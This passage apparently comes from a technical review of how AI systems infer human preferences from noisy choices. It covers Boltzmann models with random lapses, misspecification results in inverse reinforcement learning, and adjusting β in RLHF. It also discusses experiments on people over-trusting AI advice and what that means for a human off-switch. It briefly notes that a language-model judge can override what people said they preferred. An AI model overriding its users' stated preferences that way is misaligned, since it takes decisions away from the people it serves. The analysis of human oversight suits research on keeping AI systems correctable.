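Systems that learn preferences from choices also use the link between stakes and errors to infer how strong those preferences are. Someone who never made a mistake would reveal which of two outcomes they preferred, but not by how much. If people make fewer mistakes as the payoff gap widens, how often they make them also reveals the size of the gap. With β at 1, a system can infer a gap of 1 if someone chooses the better option 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 if they choose it 99.3% of the time.

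This inference goes wrong if some mistakes have nothing to do with the gap. Suppose many people compare the same two outcomes and answer at random 10% of the time. A Boltzmann fit without lapses sets the gap equal to the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

| True gap | Wrong answers | Gap in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 2.94 |
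| 100 | 5.0% | 2.94 |

The fitted values rank outcomes correctly but make a disaster look hardly worse than a moderate loss. This is dangerous when a system has to weigh risks. An action with a 99% chance of +2 and a 1% chance of −1,000 loses 8.02 on average. A system that has learned the value of each outcome by comparing it directly with doing nothing will value the action at +1.63 and take it.

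Comparisons with intermediate outcomes can reduce this distortion, because the system can add up several small gaps to estimate a large one. But people would need to compare outcomes all the way up to the disaster, and the system's estimate would still be somewhat too low.

A single slip can also badly distort a system's estimates. A system normally fits these by minimising the log-loss, which for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. If a person picks an option that is worse by 10, the log-loss is ln(1 + exp(10)), or about 10, in a pure Boltzmann model. If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random, the log-loss is about 3, and it stays there however large the gap. Narrowing the estimated gap from 10 to 9 reduces the log-loss from that answer by about 1 in the pure model, but by only about 0.0014 in the model with random answers. This is why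 the allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers protects against occasional slips.

### Earlier results on wrong models of people

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much harm a wrong model of human error does. They simulated people with various biases, such as optimism and short-sightedness, and had a program infer their goals. When the program assumed that a biased person made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour.

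When the program knew the bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, a mistake that reveals their preference. However, researchers rarely know which biases a real person has.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of human choices may not be good enough to infer people's goals. For any set of observed actions, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaved almost exactly as the model assumed but whose goals the system would get badly wrong. The construction is contrived, since the person departs from the model at precisely the actions in the data.

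Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues proved that the average error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the model. They also tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The inferred goals became more accurate as the model came closer to how the players behaved.

That proof requires strong log-concavity, which means the logarithm of each choice probability must keep curving downwards as the underlying values change. In a simple two-option choice with lapses, the logarithm levels off when an option is very bad, because people still pick it 5% of the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover people who sometimes answer at random.

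In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out when a Boltzmann model fitted to unlimited data still identifies the best course of action despite a person's mistakes. It does if, in every situation, the person chooses the best option more often than any other. Random lapses meet this condition, but a bias that misleads people most of the time does not. The result holds only in the environment where the person made the choices, so it does not apply to a new gamble like the one above.

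To rank every possible course of action correctly, the model must be right about everything except the temperature. The true temperature can depend on the person's payoffs as a whole, as long as it is the same in every situation. A Boltzmann fit would therefore still produce the right ranking if everyone's noise grew in proportion to the overall payoff scale. The ranking can be wrong if noise differs between small and large decisions in the same environment.

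Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They proved that very small errors in the model, such as a slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. For example, someone who chooses A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time, but the Boltzmann model gives them opposite preferences.

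In that case the person is close to indifferent, so they would lose little from the reversal. The follow-up's measure of error ignores the overall size of the payoffs, so it counts this as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate object in turn that the measure Hong and colleagues used can rate two sets of goals as close when they rank everything in opposite order. The two teams' theorems can both be true, because one concerns the worst case and the other an average under favourable conditions. A designer cannot use either theorem to predict how large the errors will be for a particular group of people.

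### Changing β to fit the situation

Another approach is to let β vary. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated a separate β for each type of feedback, such as demonstrating a task or comparing two attempts at it. They first asked people to pursue a known goal so they could count the mistakes, then used the resulting β to infer unknown goals.

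They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, their true goals fit the choices at least as well as any other goals, whatever β the system assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability the model gives that choice under their true goals shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. The system then puts too much trust in goals that make the mistake look intentional.

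Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people in a simple navigation game. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls. It did no harm with comparisons, where people made few mistakes anyway. In simulations, fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were optimistic.

Their advice to err toward a low β makes sense for high stakes too, since a β estimated from small payoffs can be far too high for large ones. But a low β is a poor substitute for a lapse rate. A 5% error rate at a gap of 100 requires a β of about 0.03, which implies a 49% error rate at a gap of 1. The system would then learn almost nothing from choices with small gaps.

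Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, went further and set β separately for every comparison. They gave a language model each question with the answer a person had preferred, and had it estimate the probability, D, that the preference reflected a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how abruptly it falls. An answer that looks biased therefore counts for less. Earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, which Horter and colleagues cite, had instead adjusted β for how difficult the comparison seemed, using signals such as the time people spent on it.

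Horter and colleagues tested their method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with an unbiased answer and a biased one. They trained a small language model on simulated human feedback that favored the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with their method raised this to 67.6%, while training with β fixed at any of several values lowered it to about 1.7%.

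A fixed β could not work here, because three votes for the biased answer outweigh one for the unbiased answer, however noisy the model assumes people to be. The fit favors the unbiased answer only when the average β on the unbiased votes is more than three times the average β on the biased ones. The method therefore depends on how well the judge can tell biased votes from unbiased ones. Performance improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four where it did little better than chance.

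These results don't show that the method works on real human feedback, because the researchers generated the biased preferences themselves. They also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples for each bias to check whether its scores pointed the wrong way, and reversing them if they did. Because β depends on which answer the person chose, the probabilities of the two answers no longer add up to one. The method is better understood as a way of deciding which votes to trust than as a model of how people choose. As Horter and colleagues acknowledge, it risks paternalism, since a language model can override what people said they preferred.

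Neither method makes β depend on the stakes. Ghosal and colleagues could do so by repeating their calibration with small and large payoffs. But people would still need to face real consequences during the calibration, which becomes impractical for the most serious decisions.

### Do people check AI advice more carefully when more is at stake?

The person in the off-switch game knows U and needs no help from the robot to judge its proposal. In practice, people often must judge a proposal partly from information the AI system provides, and the proposal is itself a recommendation. If they follow it too readily, they will make most of their mistakes in the cases where the system is wrong.

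In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested how stakes affect people's judgments with and without AI recommendations. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone, then the same 40 with recommendations from an AI program that was right about 28 of them. A low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. A high-stakes group could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to get it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

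When given the AI's recommendations, the high-stakes group took longer over each picture but was no more accurate. It also made more errors than the low-stakes group when the AI was wrong, a small to medium difference (r = 0.27). Following the AI wasn't a sensible way to pursue the larger bonus, because someone who always did so would have been right 70% of the time, enough for two-thirds of the small bonus but none of the large one.

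When people had answered correctly on their own and then saw a wrong recommendation, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time when the stakes were low and 33% when they were high. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). In the low-stakes group, people were more likely to keep a right answer when they took longer. Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference in the high-stakes group.

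The experiment was small, and it changed the bonus, the accuracy target and the description of the disease at once. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the experiment may not have changed how much people cared.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five much larger experiments, with 3,132 people in all. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely give the right answer.

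In the first two experiments, which offered no money for accuracy, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. Those who could ask for it declined only 6% and 3% of the time. The other three experiments compared people who had no money at stake with people who won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the last, the advice appeared automatically:

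| Experiment | AI advice | "Don't know", no stakes | "Don't know", 10 cents | Correct, no stakes | Correct, 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Third | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Fourth | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Fourth | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Fifth | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Fifth | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

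Having money at stake helped people resist the bad advice. Those who could ask for the advice gave more right answers in all three experiments when money was at stake, and in the third and fourth they asked for it less often (about 4.9 and 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.4 and 5.3). Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no significant evidence of this.

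Even so, most people still followed the advice too often. An answer was worth giving only if it had at least an even chance of being right. When advice appeared automatically and money was at stake, about 79% of responses were wrong, and people lost an average of 6.5 cents a question. They would have lost nothing by always saying that they didn't know. They also couldn't rely much on their confidence to tell when they were wrong. In the third experiment, people with money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 if they could ask for advice and 37.7 if they couldn't.

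The two studies conflict on whether higher stakes make people rely more on wrong advice. The evidence from Marcoccia and colleagues is stronger, because it comes from about 2,500 people and the gain in accuracy appeared three times. But they compared 10 cents with nothing, so their results can't show what happens when large stakes grow larger. They also made the advice far less reliable than AI advice normally is. People who are used to good advice have some reason to follow it, and may be slow to notice when it is wrong.

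If people vetoed disasters no better than they answered questions about films, their error rate of 79% would be above the 69% threshold in the off-switch example. But that threshold is for someone who stops 16% of good actions, and someone who trusts the system will stop fewer. If they approve 95% of good actions and 79% of disasters, asking them is worth 1.09, slightly more than the 0.98 from acting without asking. If they approve everything, asking is also worth 0.98, so the off switch makes no difference.
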